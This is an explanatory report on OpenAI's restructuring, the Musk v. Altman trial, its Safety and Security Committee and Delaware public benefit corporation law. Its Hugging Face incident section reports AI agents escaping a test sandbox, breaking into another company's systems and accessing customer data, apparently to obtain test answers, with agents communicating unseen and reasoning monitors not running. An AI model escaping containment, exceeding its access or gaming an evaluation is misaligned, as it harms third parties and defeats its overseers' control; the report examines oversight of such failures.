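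### What the nonprofit gave up

The table draws mostly on the comparison by Not For Private Gain.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit in charge of management | No more than a minority shareholder's rights | Foundation appoints directors and can remove them |
| Mission ahead of profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
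| Financial claim | About 2% of equity (press report), plus all profits above the caps | About $30 billion (press report) | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No special right |
| Attorneys general | Oversight through the nonprofit's control of the business | Almost no oversight of the business | Oversight of the Foundation's powers and of the agreed terms |

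Control of AGI could have become the nonprofit's most important right. Until the restructuring, Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could in principle have decided not to sell AGI at all.

In its charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The December plan did not mention this clause. It survived because the attorneys general insisted on the charter, but OpenAI did not put it in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding.

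The financial exchange is harder to judge because it depends on how much profit OpenAI eventually pays out. According to the order on FindLaw, the original cap on investors' profits was "north of $250 billion" in total. Ignoring the small direct stake, the nonprofit would have received only the profit above the cap under the old structure, whereas it receives 26% of all profit under the new one. If the cap was $250 billion, the old arrangement is better for the nonprofit when OpenAI pays out more than about $338 billion ($250 billion divided by 0.74). A higher cap would raise that threshold proportionally.

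Under the new terms, the nonprofit gave up most of its claim on the extremely large payouts that the caps were meant for, and got a larger share of smaller ones. If OpenAI pays out $200 billion, the nonprofit gets $52 billion instead of nothing. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $260 billion instead of $750 billion.

This probably overstates the loss, because the total cap was growing. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 entitled it to as much as $60 billion, and that limit was due to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. After ten increases, the limit on that investment alone would have been about $370 billion. If most of OpenAI's profits arrived late, the caps might have left little for the nonprofit.

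The warrant partly makes up for the lost caps. It gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The October valuation was about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would require OpenAI to be worth roughly $5 trillion, or more if it issued new shares in the meantime. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the deadline rewards the Foundation for speed when it is supposed to be the cautious party.

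### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk donated about $38 million to OpenAI between 2016 and 2020. He filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024, and by the time of the injunction ruling it contained 26 claims against Altman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI, Microsoft and others. He also named Bonta as a defendant, because Bonta had not responded to efforts to add him as a plaintiff. In April 2025 Bonta declined to join Musk's side.

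Fortune (2026) reported that two of Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI remained by the time of the trial: breach of charitable trust, and unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had unfairly profited at his expense. OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless and part of a pattern of harassment.

OpenAI argued that Musk had no standing (the right to bring the case) because he had no special interest as a donor and because much of his money had gone through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds that legally owned it once he had paid in. Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she found the evidence unclear on whether he had attached conditions to his gifts, but thought a jury should hear it.

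Some of that evidence was embarrassing for OpenAI. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". When Microsoft executives read about OpenAI's commercial plans in 2018, their chief technology officer wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans".

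Musk's own record was also awkward for him. In 2017 he had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". Altman sent him draft terms for the capped-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk did not reply to either. But there was no evidence that Altman told him the size of the cap, or that OpenAI was moving substantially all of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

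On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict. Musk had three years to sue, according to Fortune (2026), so the alleged wrong needed to have come to light after about August 2021. But he had publicly complained in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

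The jury never decided whether there was a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached it. It also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with any breach, or rule on OpenAI's defense that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. At trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos. He later stressed to the Daily Journal that the jury had made no finding on the charitable trust.

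Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No ruling on an appeal had been publicly reported by early December 2026. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) describes a possible second phase of the case on whether OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition. A separate antitrust lawsuit by Musk's companies goes to a jury in Texas in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), but it concerns the chatbot market, not OpenAI's charitable purpose.

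The verdict shows why donors are a weak substitute for an attorney general. OpenAI moved away from its original form over several years, through a capped-profit company, an exclusive license and a series of larger investments. A donor who sues at the first step may have little to complain about, but waiting until the last may mean missing the deadline for suing. Few donors could afford such a case. Musk could, but he had an obvious commercial interest in winning, because he owned a competing AI lab and wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages and Altman's removal from the board.

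The lawsuit may still have affected the restructuring. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, told Local News Matters that the March 2025 ruling was in effect a win for Musk, because it showed that the judge saw potential merit in his claim. Two months later, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. It needed billions from investors, which gave it good reason to avoid a structure that a judge had said she might undo.

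### How much did enforcement change?

The Delaware Department of Justice attributes OpenAI's reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. The attorneys general have an obvious interest in taking credit, but the documents largely support the claim. Management had considered removing the nonprofit from control since 2022 and announced in 2024 that it would do so. A year later OpenAI signed an agreement to keep the nonprofit in control in exchange for the states' promise not to object.

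Management may have had its own reasons to keep part of the old structure. In February 2025, while Musk was trying to buy OpenAI, the Financial Times reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off hostile bids, as Not For Private Gain notes. The Class N shares give the nonprofit such rights. And because nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the business's board, letting the Foundation appoint the business's directors partly meant letting the existing directors reappoint themselves.

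The attorneys general deserve most of the credit for the terms that require directors to ignore profits when they decide safety questions, a safety committee chaired by someone outside the business's board, and quarterly meetings with a state official, because a takeover defense doesn't require any of them.

They probably also increased the nonprofit's stake. The $30 billion stake reported in January 2025 was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on which of two valuations one uses. At the October valuation of about $500 billion, that stake would have been worth $44 billion to $96 billion. The nonprofit got a stake worth $130 billion, so the larger percentage added between $35 billion and $86 billion. But the $30 billion was never an official offer, and some of the increase might have come from ordinary bargaining or from Musk's bid.

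OpenAI argues that a rich Foundation can do more for humanity than a poor one with stronger legal rights. OpenAI's founders had realized by 2017 that donations would not pay for AGI. The nonprofit had done little philanthropy, but it now plans to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. OpenAI told Bloomberg Government that the Foundation was "already one of the best resourced nonprofits ever". Jennings largely accepted this reasoning, provided that the mission came first on safety matters.

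The critics object to the comparison with the December plan. They argue that OpenAI had no right to carry out that plan, so dropping parts of it was not much of a concession. Compared with the structure that existed until 2025, the public lost the mission's priority in most decisions, the nonprofit's control of AGI and the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps. Not For Private Gain describes the final terms as a substantial improvement on the first proposal, but concludes that the restructuring as a whole "plainly does not advance" the charitable mission.

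The critics are right to judge the restructuring against what the charity already had rather than against OpenAI's opening proposal. An attorney general's job is to protect what a charity already has, and a company that expects to bargain will ask for more than it needs. But the old rights were probably weaker in practice than on paper. The board that held them had failed to replace the chief executive, and it would have had even more trouble refusing to sell AGI against the wishes of the same staff and investors. The attorneys general appear to have preserved the authority that someone might realistically use and let OpenAI buy out much of the rest.

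They could do this because OpenAI badly wanted them not to object. That leverage mostly disappeared when the deal closed. It would return if OpenAI sought a merger or a new mission, but the list of events that require notice does not include the release of a dangerous model. The attorneys general might first hear about such a release at the next quarterly meeting, when the model could have been on sale for weeks.

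## A committee that can halt a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can require OpenAI Group to add safeguards to a dangerous model before it goes on sale, or to hold back its release.

OpenAI created the committee in 2024, as it began training its next major model. At first the committee was advisory. Security Magazine reported that it would carry out a 90-day review and then send recommendations to the full board. The restructuring agreements of October 2025 put in writing its power to halt a release. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Longterm Wiki lists Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman as members as of October 2025. D'Angelo was one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

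### From test results to launch

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Employees test it first. Under OpenAI's safety framework, its internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. Before launch, the Safety and Security Committee conducts what Kolter calls a "final review".

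The committee depends heavily on the company for information. Kolter has the right to observe meetings of OpenAI Group's board, and the committee can ask for more data. But outsiders don't know who briefs the members, how long before a launch they see test results, whether safety staff can talk to them without a manager present, or which problems the company must report while a model is still in training.

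The members then decide what to require, such as another round of tests, limits on who can use the model, or a month's delay. The California Attorney General's memorandum forbids them to weigh shareholders' lost profits against the risk.

The committee's right to approve or refuse comes from a contract with OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out in a September review of the restructuring agreements that OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. It is therefore hard to tell how far the right extends. It clearly covers launches, and it might also cover restarting a risky experiment, since the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment". Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed its contract with the Pentagon, and to confirm that the committee's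 rights would survive a stock market listing.

Suppose the committee asks for a month's delay and the chief executive launches next week anyway. OpenAI Group would presumably be in breach of contract, but the committee might not be able to enforce the contract by itself. The Foundation's full board would probably have to authorize a lawsuit or replace the business's directors. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the business's board, so they would have to sue a company they direct or remove themselves from its board. They could perhaps change the committee's membership instead, since boards can usually choose who sits on their committees. California's attorney general could go to court over a breach of the memorandum if he found out in time.

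An open fight like this is unlikely. A company preparing to go public would not want investors to read that it had overruled its own safety committee, so management would probably bargain with the committee. Its members would be in a strong position just before a launch, when a public resignation would do the most damage. Their position would be much weaker if the full board had already promised investors the launch date.

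### Two formal delays

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He said the committee had met no pushback.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects what OpenAI does, because he was under oath and described specific uses of the committee's power. But he had some reason to make the committee look effective, as did OpenAI, a defendant in the case.

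Kolter's public testimony does not establish which models the committee held back, for how long or why, so it is unclear how much the delays mattered. The committee is powerful if it held back a flagship model for two months and management accepted this without complaint, but OpenAI might well have waited anyway if the committee only asked for an extra week of tests that the safety staff already wanted. The committee has existed since 2024, so one or both delays may have come before the restructuring agreements, in which case the attorneys general can't take credit for them.

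The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Management may have found the requests trivial, or the members may have avoided asking for anything they expected Altman to refuse.

The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. A member can hold up a launch by asking for more data, without accusing anyone of recklessness or winning a vote. Employees will also learn which questions the committee tends to ask, and the next team will run those tests earlier to avoid losing a week at the end. This kind of influence takes little effort, but it works only for risks the members know to ask about.

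The committee has presumably conducted at least one final review since Kolter testified. OpenAI launched its Astra model in early September 2026, and the committee has the last word on such releases, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site carrying a TechCrunch story. OpenAI had already concluded that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. At the start of that month, it had not yet updated the framework to list the safeguards such a model needs. If the committee reviewed Astra in the usual way, it may have had to judge new safeguards without a published standard. OpenAI has not disclosed what the committee concluded.

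### The Hugging Face incident

The hardest known test of OpenAI's safety oversight came in July 2026. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and they accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

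The dates below come mostly from Not For Private Gain's review.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team notices that agents working on separate tasks are communicating, but does not grasp what this means |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| July 4 | Agents crash an internal OpenAI server |
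| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations after a repair |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses that someone has broken into its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its own models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report on the incident |
| November 16 | California's attorney general sues OpenAI |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in, reported it to the police and disclosed it first. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were behind it, and Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI realized this only after Hugging Face had gone public. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack. In either version, an outside company discovered the problem before OpenAI's management did, and the committee probably knew no sooner than management.

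No public evidence shows whether anyone told the committee's members about the warning signs in May and June, or asked them before the evaluations resumed on July 7. A few days after the disclosure, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI was also briefing the committee regularly on its new security controls, according to DoControl, a security company. Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent safety incidents by early September, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach.

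The power to halt a release could not have prevented the damage, which happened during testing. To prevent it, the committee would have had to set rules for experiments in advance. For example, it could have required that after any escape, evaluations stay off until its members had received an explanation and agreed to a restart. Under that rule, the crash on July 4 would have required a decision from the committee before July 7, while there was still time to prevent the attack. Part-time directors can decide which events must stop the work, even though they can't monitor thousands of agents.

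The committee did not need much foresight to ask about containment. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, wrote after the disclosure that AI developers had long expected an incident like this, and called this "an open secret" (Toner, 2026). If insiders knew, a committee that oversees safety practices should have known too and asked how OpenAI would detect an escape. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

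A well-informed committee might still have let the evaluations continue, since the risk is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI's own responders knew far more than any outside director, and they misjudged the danger. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing, although Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's case the most serious and attributes the other two to configuration mistakes.

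The committee needs better access to information if nobody told it about the warning signs, but better judgment or more technical help if its members were told and agreed to proceed. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing a list of what the members learned and when.

OpenAI slowed down afterwards. It accepted stricter controls that took up research time, and in August it paused part of Astra's training and testing until the work met a new security standard. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. In September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). These steps were probably expensive, so they could be important evidence that something was constraining the company, but there is no public sign that the committee ordered them. Public embarrassment, the threat of legal action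 and management's alarm are enough to explain them.

### The Foundation as a defendant

California's lawsuit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside OpenAI Group. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it kept testing dangerous models in an environment it knew to be flawed. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint. It would be useful to know how many of these incidents the committee had heard about.

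The state brought the case under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which would apply to any company, rather than over the restructuring memorandum. The penalties could be trivial. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, so the total would be $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Court orders on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

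OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the lawsuit singles out one company for a challenge that every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

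The Foundation's directors are supposed to find out whether the business was careless, but because of the lawsuit, a frank written finding that it was could become evidence against both the Foundation and the business. The directors' lawyers will probably advise them to write down as little as possible. The lawsuit also gives the directors a strong reason to demand answers from management.

### Independence

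When the restructuring closed, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the business's board. Transformer reported at the time that the Foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two more directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. It announced the appointments on the same day it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

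Not For Private Gain counted ten Foundation directors in early September, six of whom had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Altman holds investments in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, financial companies that also buy from OpenAI. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published in October, adds that D'Angelo owns part of Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

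D'Angelo's business ties matter most here, assuming he still sits on the committee. The realistic worry is that people whose businesses depend on OpenAI's growth will tend to find its plans reasonable. He is unlikely to approve a dangerous launch for the money, because delaying one model would barely affect the value of Quora or Cerebras.

On safety questions, the overlap causes less legal conflict than it first appears to, because the mission is supposed to decide the matter on both boards. But there is still a practical conflict. Suppose a director approves a budget in the morning that assumes Astra will be on sale by September, then joins the Foundation's board in the afternoon to discuss whether it should be. She has already heard management's arguments and may have helped make the plan, so she is a poor choice to check it.

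The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, 2026, weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano. The OpenAI Foundation also gave him a seat on the committee. While at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training AI models on people's judgments. He left in 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and later worked on AI standards for the US government.

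His views are unusual for a corporate director. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Two months later, California's complaint quoted a warning of a "meaningful risk" in the same words as his statement, but attributed it to current and former OpenAI employees.

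Christiano probably adds more to the committee than a single vote. He can recognize a weak safety test and ask technical questions that a banker would not think of. His resignation in protest would also be very bad publicity for OpenAI. The *OpenAI Report Card*, however, describes the appointment as closer to a public relations move than to proactive governance. The timing partly supports this suspicion, since OpenAI appointed him during the uproar over the incident and about a week after it released Astra. But if OpenAI had wanted only good publicity, it could have chosen someone less alarmed.

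Christiano asked people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and said that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He was encouraged that the other members were taking the risks seriously. There is no public evidence yet that his presence changed any of the committee's decisions.

### Staff

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the business. The Foundation announced its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking, and still had no chief executive in September.

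Without staff, members have to rely on summaries written by the people whose work they are reviewing. A report on a new model might cover hundreds of tests. Kolter and Christiano could probably spot a missing test or a suspicious result, given the time, but they can't rerun the experiments or read through thousands of an agent's actions over a weekend. A few full-time analysts with access to OpenAI's systems could do that work, and could also attend internal safety meetings and tell the members about problems earlier.

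The Foundation can afford its own team. Twenty people costing $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of the $1 billion that the Foundation planned in March to spend over the following year. It could also use its right to staff from OpenAI Group at no charge. They would be less independent than the Foundation's own employees but much better than no staff at all.

The reason may be that OpenAI's leaders don't see oversight as the Foundation's job. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor answered that it was a grantmaking organization, and described the business as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety". This is a fair description of who does the daily work, but it is more worrying coming from the chair of the board that has to check whether the business ensures safety.

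OpenAI's own safety staff may also have become a weaker source of information. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the team was disbanded, nobody has explained publicly who now prepares its assessments for the committee.

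Two later developments might help. In October Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee and others. They evidently saw the committee as a place to appeal over management's head. In November OpenAI began working with four outside organizations that will assess its models and safeguards on its premises (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). If those assessors could report directly to the committee, its members would have a source of technical evidence independent of management.

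### Two campaigners' reviews

The most detailed public check on the restructuring agreements comes from Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the restructuring. Its September 2026 review rates 20 commitments. Two items have changed since then. Christiano's appointment fulfilled the requirement for a second Foundation-only director. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed in late October, and OpenAI's first annual report on its mission does not appear to have come out by early December.

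| Rating | September 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | 6 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | 8 |
| Potentially in breach | 3 | 3 |
| Partial, uncertain or pending | 4 | 2 |
| Apparently overdue | 0 | 1 |

The totals are easy to misread because they give keeping the headquarters in California the same weight as putting the mission first in safety decisions. "Presumed compliant" mostly means that nobody has seen evidence of a breach, and several commitments with that rating involve documents or meetings that OpenAI keeps private. The review therefore reflects how little outsiders can check as much as OpenAI's conduct.

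The three possible breaches concern the rule that safety decisions serve only the mission, the Foundation's resources, and the independence of OpenAI Group's directors. These matter much more than most of the others, but the evidence for them is uneven. The lack of visible staff is a good reason to doubt that the Foundation has the resources it needs. The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence that directors put shareholders first, because employees with no interest in the share price can also misread a warning. Under a narrow definition of independence, OpenAI Group's board already complies, since Altman is its only member from management.

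The *OpenAI Report Card* is harsher and somewhat less careful. It finds that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements" for nonprofit control, but not the intent. It treats the disputed break-up of the preparedness team as a fact. It also criticizes OpenAI for dropping the word "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring, whereas Not For Private Gain rates the commitment to leave the mission unchanged as fulfilled because it hasn't changed since then. These findings are compatible, but someone who read only one of the reviews would get a very different impression of OpenAI.

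OpenAI may argue that the annual report is not late, because the first one should cover a full year and would come out after that year ends. Not For Private Gain has asked for the report to include how OpenAI defines a safety decision, what resources the committee gets and how the company told the committee about past incidents. Some of this might help competitors or become evidence in California's lawsuit. The lengths of the two formal delays Kolter described and the reasons for them would be much less sensitive, and publishing them would show better than anything else in the report whether the committee can make OpenAI wait when waiting is expensive.

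## Public benefit corporation charters

OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general forbids its directors to consider shareholders' lost profits when they decide safety questions. Delaware's public benefit corporation law, which covers both OpenAI Group and Anthropic, is much looser. It requires directors to weigh profit against other interests but leaves how to weigh them almost entirely to the directors.

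### What directors must do

A company becomes a public benefit corporation by naming at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates the company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of a negative one, on people or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The effect can be artistic, religious, medical, technological or of almost any other kind.

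The "specific" public benefit named in a charter can be very vague. Anthropic's is responsible AI development for humanity's long-term good, which a director could use to defend either releasing a powerful model in March, so that a careful company leads the field, or holding it back until September. Compliance would be far easier to judge if a charter banned releasing any model that helps amateurs make a pathogen. Such a ban would also restrict the founders, which may be why labs don't write charters that way.

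Directors must balance the stockholders' money, the interests of the people affected and the public benefit, but the statute does not set their relative weights. In the earlier example, a lab's safety staff want a three-month delay that would cost $500 million. Investors may sue the directors for giving the public too much weight if they agree to the delay, or too little if they launch on time.

A court would apply the same test to both decisions. The directors are protected if they were informed and disinterested and the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that read the test results and argued about them for an afternoon would probably pass, whichever decision it made. A director could fail by voting without opening the report, or by taking money from a rival that wanted the delay. The law therefore allows the directors to give up the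 $500 million but almost never requires it.

The word "disinterested" is also weaker than it sounds. Under the statute, owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, so a director whose shares will gain $50 million from a launch can still vote on it.

Even a director who balances interests badly is unlikely to owe damages. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Since 2020, a director who fails to balance interests but has no conflict of interest is not, by default, treated as disloyal or acting in bad faith. A company can choose a stricter rule in its certificate of incorporation.

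Directors of ordinary companies can also turn down a profitable customer or delay a product if they can plausibly connect the decision to the company's long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them. A public benefit charter matters most when directors cannot make that argument, for example when someone offers to buy the whole company at a very high price.

In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Ortutay (2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, on Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis argues that because Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought Twitter was worth, refusing would have breached the directors' duties, even if they thought he was the wrong person to "police the public square". A benefit charter would have let them consider that worry. This is an advantage for an AI lab whose directors fear that a rich buyer would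 drop its safety practices.

The charter also makes donations easier to defend. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Stockholders of an ordinary company might well have challenged such a pledge as a waste of their money.

### What stockholders get to read

A public benefit corporation must give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how well it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the board's standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the corporation's success.

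The board picks the objectives and the standards, so a lab could report a 40% increase in the number of researchers who use its models for free and omit how often its agents had escaped from a test environment. The law doesn't require an outside audit, although a company can commit itself to one in its certificate or bylaws.

Delaware doesn't require the company to publish the statement either. Ebrahim describes the duty as an annual report to shareholders and the public, which is stricter than Delaware's rule. OpenAI Group must publish a yearly report on its mission, but that requirement comes from its agreement with California.

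Ortutay contrasts these charters with "Don't Be Evil", a legally non-binding motto that Google featured in its 2004 prospectus. A benefit charter legally binds the directors, but the difference is smaller than it appears because so few people can enforce the charter.

### Who can sue

Directors owe no duty under the benefit provisions to the people those provisions are meant to help. If a lab carelessly releases a model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital, the patients may have other claims against the lab, but they can't sue its directors for poorly balancing their interests against those of stockholders.

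Only stockholders can bring that claim, and they need a minimum holding. Ordinary corporations have no such minimum for suits that stockholders bring on the company's behalf, according to the online casebook platform H2O. For a public benefit corporation without a stock market listing, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI Group's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, 2% is worth roughly $10 billion, so only a handful of investors could sue.

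For a listed company, the threshold for suing is the lesser of 2% of the shares and $2 million worth of stock. At Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Plaintiffs can pool their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each would just qualify. If the company were worth $1 trillion, together they would own 0.0002% of it.

A union pension fund could easily meet this threshold, and so could a well-funded campaign group that bought stock in order to sue. But the group would have to buy before the directors made the decision it wanted to challenge, because a plaintiff suing on the company's behalf must normally have owned stock at that time.

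Investors also have little reason to sue for the public's sake. Suppose a fund with $2 million of stock in the trillion-dollar company sues and wins a delay that mostly benefits the public and costs the company $500 million. If the share price falls in proportion, the fund loses only about $1,000 on its stock. But the lawsuit could easily cost it more than a million dollars, and any damages would usually go to the company.

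The low threshold can also work against the public benefit. An investor who thinks the directors gave up too much profit can sue to enforce the balance under the same $2 million threshold, and far more investors probably have that complaint than the opposite one. Most would also lose, because the test is just as lenient toward directors in their suits, but a board might still delay fewer launches if it expected a lawsuit each time.

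### How a company drops the status

Delaware used to make it harder for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still required approval from two-thirds of a company's voting stock to give up its public benefit through an amendment or merger. In the original act, the Delaware General Assembly also gave some stockholders appraisal rights, which let them demand a fair price for their shares if they objected to an ordinary company becoming a public benefit corporation.

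The 2020 amendments removed both rules, and the section that contained them now covers only mergers involving nonprofits. To drop the status, a company amends its certificate in the usual way, which requires a board proposal and a majority of the voting stock. Before 2020, holders of 40% of the votes could have blocked the change, but now they can't unless the company's certificate requires a larger majority.

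The change made the status more attractive to founders and investors, because they knew they could give it up later. It also means the statute protects a lab's mission only as long as the people who control the lab want to keep it. At OpenAI, the Foundation has to approve any change to the stated mission. At Anthropic, the co-founders' special share carries a majority of the general vote, but the amendment would have to come from a board whose majority the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. In both cases the protection comes from a body other than the stockholders, and benefit corporation law doesn't require a company to have one.

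### Benefit corporations in practice

Early benefit corporations in other industries had a poor record on disclosure. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by J. Haskell Murray, a law professor at Belmont University, found that fewer than one in ten had complied in states that require a public report. Most were small companies, and some may not have known about the rule, but a lab with a large legal department should.

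Investors don't seem to mind public benefit status much. In *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found that ordinary profit-seeking venture capital funds were willing to back public benefit corporations. This could mean that investors think a public purpose is good for business, or that they don't expect it to cost them anything. The law makes the second explanation quite plausible.

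Delaware created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and legal commentators still noted years later that no court had ruled on what the balancing duty requires. The lack of rulings is weak evidence about how directors behave, because suits to enforce the duty would be so hard to win that few would be filed even if directors ignored the public benefit completely.

An AI company's stated purpose is a poor guide to its legal form. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the missions of three labs. Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary corporation, promises to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". This is very close to Anthropic's stated benefit, but it is not backed by a benefit charter.

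### xAI's quiet exit

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and incorporated it as a benefit corporation in Nevada. Its purpose, "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", was even broader than Anthropic's. Peterson, in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, described xAI as following OpenAI and Anthropic in choosing an unusual structure.

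Nevada's disclosure rules are stricter than Delaware's. According to The Decoder, xAI would need an outsider to assess its impact every year and would have to publish a report.

xAI gave up the status in May 2024. It made no public announcement, and outsiders learned of the change in 2025, when CNBC reported on records that xAI had filed with Nevada's secretary of state. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarizes that report and notes that Musk was fighting OpenAI in court at the time of the change.

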